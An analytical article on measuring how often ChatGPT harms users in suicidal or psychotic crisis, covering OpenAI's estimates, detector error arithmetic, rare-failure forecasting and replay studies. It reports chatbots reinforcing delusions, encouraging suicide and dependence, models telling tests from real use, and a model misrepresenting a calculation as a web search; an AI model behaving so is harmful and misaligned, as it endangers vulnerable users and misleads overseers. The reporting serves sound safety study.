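A small share of ChatGPT users write to the chatbot while they are thinking of suicide or losing touch with reality, and a bad reply could make things worse. OpenAI's records contain conversations that went badly, but they are hard to find among billions of ordinary messages. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life, as Mills Rodrigo recounts in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimates how common conversations involving suicidal thoughts or psychosis are and how much retraining had improved ChatGPT's replies.

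### Small shares of a very large number

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians and wrote guides that list the warning signs of each kind of crisis and describe good and bad replies. Using these guides, it estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and in 0.01% of messages. About 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, and 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appear among 0.15% of weekly users and in 0.03% of messages. Some people fall into more than one group.

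ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares meant that roughly 560,000 people a week showed signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. By late 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news item on an OpenAI press briefing. If the shares have not changed, the weekly numbers are now about 840,000 and 1.8 million.

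These are counts of people in distress, many of whom would have been in distress even without a chatbot. They measure the hazard, but the risk also depends on how often ChatGPT replies badly.

### Real traffic and hard cases

OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways. It estimated the change in real conversations, asked clinicians to rate replies to difficult ones, and ran an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic.

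| Topic | Real traffic: fall in undesired replies | Hard cases rated by clinicians: fall in undesired replies | Automated test on hard cases: failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 73% → 8% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 23% → 9% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 3% |

The first and last columns compare the retrained model of October 2025 with the GPT-5 version of August. The clinicians compared the retrained model with GPT-4o, an older model, so their figures measure the change from a different baseline.

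The real-traffic column matters most to users, but OpenAI did not publish the rates behind it. A 65% fall could take the rate from 30 bad replies per 100 such conversations to about 10, or from 3 to about 1. Retraining may not explain the whole fall, because OpenAI had also added other safeguards, such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models. As with Waymo's school-bus fix, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of retraining from that of the other safeguards.

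The automated test also exaggerates the contrast because of how OpenAI chose its cases. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company built the new tests on psychosis and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two models each fail in 1% of conversations, but in different ones, they are equally safe in use. Yet on a test made of the first model's failures, the first would score close to zero and the second about 99%. Failures fell by 90% and 95% on the two new tests, but by a little under half on two older tests about self-harm. Retraining may have concentrated on the new topics, but the choice of cases probably explains some of the gap.

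OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, so multiplying the 9% failure rate on suicide and self-harm by 1.8 million people would not give a valid estimate of how many get a bad reply each week. The retraining also raised the rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, from 49% to 52%.

Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies in all. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair. Two raters who each misjudged 15% of replies at random would agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Such errors would make improvements look smaller. If the true share of bad replies fell from 40% to 10%, these raters would report a fall from 43% to 22%, about a half instead of three-quarters. But some of the disagreement may reflect different views of good care, in which case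 there is no single true share.

OpenAI reported two improvements in 2026, both measured on hard or simulated cases. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, and training that helps ChatGPT notice risk building up over time. Safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm rose by 50%. This figure is hard to interpret without a starting rate, because a rise from 60% safe to 90% would remove three-quarters of the failures, while a rise from 20% to 30% would remove only an eighth. By October, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI had reported that newer models followed its policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The May update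 included no new estimate of how many users are in crisis.

### Why most flags are wrong

Clinicians cannot read billions of messages, so a program has to pick out the relevant ones, and it makes mistakes. Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 is relevant. The detector catches 90% of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. In a million messages:

relevant messages: 100, of which the detector flags 90

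other messages: 999,900, of which it flags about 1,000

share of flags that are right = 90 / 1,090 ≈ 8%

The detector classifies 99.9% of all messages correctly, but eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms because relevant messages are so rare. Counting every flag as a relevant message would give 1,090 per million, eleven times the true number.

A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people. If it wrongly flagged only 1 message in 10,000 but caught only 50 of the 100 relevant ones, a third of its flags would be correct. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Detectors can also make both kinds of error. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes an independent study in which crisis alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios and failed to appear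 in some higher-risk ones.

### Recovering the true rate

If the detector's two error rates are known, algebra gives the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

= (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0001

That is 1 in 10,000, the correct rate. But the formula works badly for rare events because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the analyst still assumes that the detector flags 1 ordinary message per 1,000 when it really flags 1.1, the estimate doubles. If it really flags 0.9, the estimate is below zero.

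A more dependable way is to have people check a random sample of the flags. If clinicians read 1,000 of the 1,090 flagged messages, they would find about 83 relevant, or 8.3%, which implies about 90 correctly flagged messages per million. They no longer need to know the false-flag rate, but they do need to know how many relevant messages the detector missed, which is harder to find out. In this example it missed only ten, among almost a million unflagged messages. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would almost certainly contain none of them, and by the rule of three that result is compatible with as many as 3,000 missed messages per million.

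Reviewers can find more of the missed messages by looking where misses are likely. Suppose eight of the ten missed messages are among the 10,000 that the detector scored just below its cut-off. Reviewers who read half of those 10,000 would find about four, and each would count as two because only half were read. Engineers use the same weighting when they make rare crashes common in a simulator. The estimate then reaches 98 per million, but it still omits the two messages with no obvious warning signs, which may include an ordinary question from a person hiding a plan for suicide.

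OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates or a margin of error for the percentages it reported. It called these percentages its best current estimates and said they may change materially as its methods improve.

### Forecasting the worst query

Before a release, developers have no real traffic in which to count failures. They might test a model on a few thousand queries and then serve billions, so a behaviour that never appeared in testing can appear on the first day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, proposes a way to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred.

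Their method relies on the randomness in a chatbot's choice of words, which means that a query it refuses nearly every time may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It is much more informative than a single pass or fail because it shows how close the model came to failing.

They then ask how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for floods, deals with this kind of question. For many kinds of data, the largest values in a big sample follow one of only three general patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, and proceed as follows:

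1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). The score spreads out probabilities that are all close to zero.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores. For each, note what fraction of the test queries scored at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction against the score. Under the Gumbel pattern, the points should lie close to a line.
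4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

If p is written as 1 in 10^k, the straight line means that k shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries. In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is 1 in a million (k = 6) and the highest is 1 in 10,000 (k = 4), so each tenfold increase multiplies k by two-thirds.

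| Number of queries | k | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

The test found no query that worked even once in a thousand tries, but the forecast is that a million queries would include one that works about once in fifteen tries. The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the slope. If k shrank by a quarter each time instead of a third, the last forecast would be 1 in 49. The line is fitted to only ten points, so errors of that size are easy to make.

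Harm can also come from many queries that are each unlikely to cause it. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. But the average error was about fiftyfold, which implies that the forecasts outside that range were often off by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by about 250-fold on average. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with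 34% for the extreme-value method.

Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller and more realistic trial, the team sampled whole answers from a Claude model and looked for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its tries. The team did not test conversations about suicide or psychosis, where no single sentence or keyword marks a bad reply.

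The largest extrapolation in the study was about a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use is a millionfold extrapolation, and Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold that far but have not shown it. They also drew the test queries and later queries from the same source, whereas real users rephrase requests after a refusal and bring new kinds of request as models improve.

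### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a way to forecast how often a new model will give bad replies in ordinary use. The researchers take recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A separate AI grader checks each reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the share of replies it marks as bad is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks real replies, so the researchers can compare the forecast with the actual rate.

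Models can often tell when they are being tested, and this problem has grown as they have improved. Replay helps with this too. When another copy of GPT-5.2 classified records of the model's behaviour, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from replayed ones.

The main trial was on GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The researchers registered their forecasts in advance and revised the method after release, but before looking at the results. The table shows the number of bad replies per 100,000 for the three categories closest to the crises in the 2025 estimates.

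| Kind of bad reply | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encourages harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

In all three rows, assuming that the new model would behave like the old one would have given a better forecast. The misses in the first two rows could easily be chance. There were about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, so a forecast of 3.1 per 100,000 rests on about six bad replies at most, and a count of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.1 to 6.5 per 100,000. Chance cannot explain the miss in the third row, where replies that encourage dependence became two and a half times as common and the forecast did not predict the increase.

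The method did better overall. Over three releases, forecast and observed rates for the 20 categories were strongly correlated (0.91), and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. Among harmful-content categories whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests on hard cases. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, which is no better than chance. Its largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which was 21 times as common as forecast.

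Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. If the replay had matched the product exactly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software differences more easily than they can predict what users will ask next month.

Some limits will be harder to remove. The researchers replay only the next reply, but the reported cases of serious harm mostly followed long exchanges in which user and chatbot influenced each other. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, though that result is for all 20 categories combined. The sample also excludes people who do not allow OpenAI to train on their chats, and all chats in ChatGPT's temporary mode, which someone with suicidal thoughts may well prefer. Finally, the method cannot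 find failures that are missing from the sample, and one that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing among a million replayed ones.

### Who checks the figures

OpenAI defines a bad reply, builds the grader that detects it and publishes the results. Comparing forecasts with later observations only partly addresses this lack of independence, because the same grader produces both. If the grader wrongly marked 2 harmless replies per 100,000 as unsafe help with self-harm, more than half of the observed 3.7 per 100,000 would be false alarms, and the forecast and observation would still agree.

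The definitions also change, as OpenAI warned in 2025 that they would. The probability of failure on demand is the rate of bad replies divided by the rate of relevant messages, but it can't be calculated by combining the 2025 estimates with the GPT-5.4 study, because their definitions, users, models and dates differ. In the 2025 estimates, 30 messages per 100,000 showed signs of emotional attachment. In the GPT-5.4 study, 32 replies per 100,000 encouraged dependence. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an impossible failure rate of more than 100%. The public still has no figure for how often ChatGPT replies badly to someone in crisis.

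OpenAI has acknowledged on its alignment blog that independent researchers generally cannot see the real conversations on which the best evidence depends. Mills Rodrigo blames companies' deliberate secrecy for much of what the public and clinicians do not know. As a partial substitute for private data, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to forecast how often failures would occur. Forecasts based on OpenAI's private data were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4, which is still accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones.

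The largest independent test, published by the nonprofit Transluce in August 2026, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models from several companies. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis. They still sometimes went along with requests for stories or role-play about the user's own death, which Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* describes as the main blind spot. These results support OpenAI's report that its models have improved. Because the users were simulated, the results do not show how often such conversations happen or go wrong in real use.

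The best evidence on what happened to the people involved comes from hospitals, since none of these measurements cover it. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched patients' records for mentions of AI and found 28 people whose use of a chatbot had worsened psychotic symptoms, according to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026). The 28 made up 0.013% of the centre's psychiatric patients, and for 17 of them it was a first episode. In 18 cases the chatbot reinforced ideas that were already distorted, and in three it seemed to set off symptoms in people who had been healthy.

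The 0.013% figure is probably too low, since it includes only patients whose clinicians learned about the chatbot and wrote it down. It is also a share of psychiatric patients, not of chatbot users. Calculating a rate of harm per user would require records of both the conversations and what happened afterwards for the same people. The hospital's staff don't know how many other people had similar conversations and were unharmed or helped by them, and OpenAI, which knows how many such conversations there were, doesn't know how the users fared afterwards.
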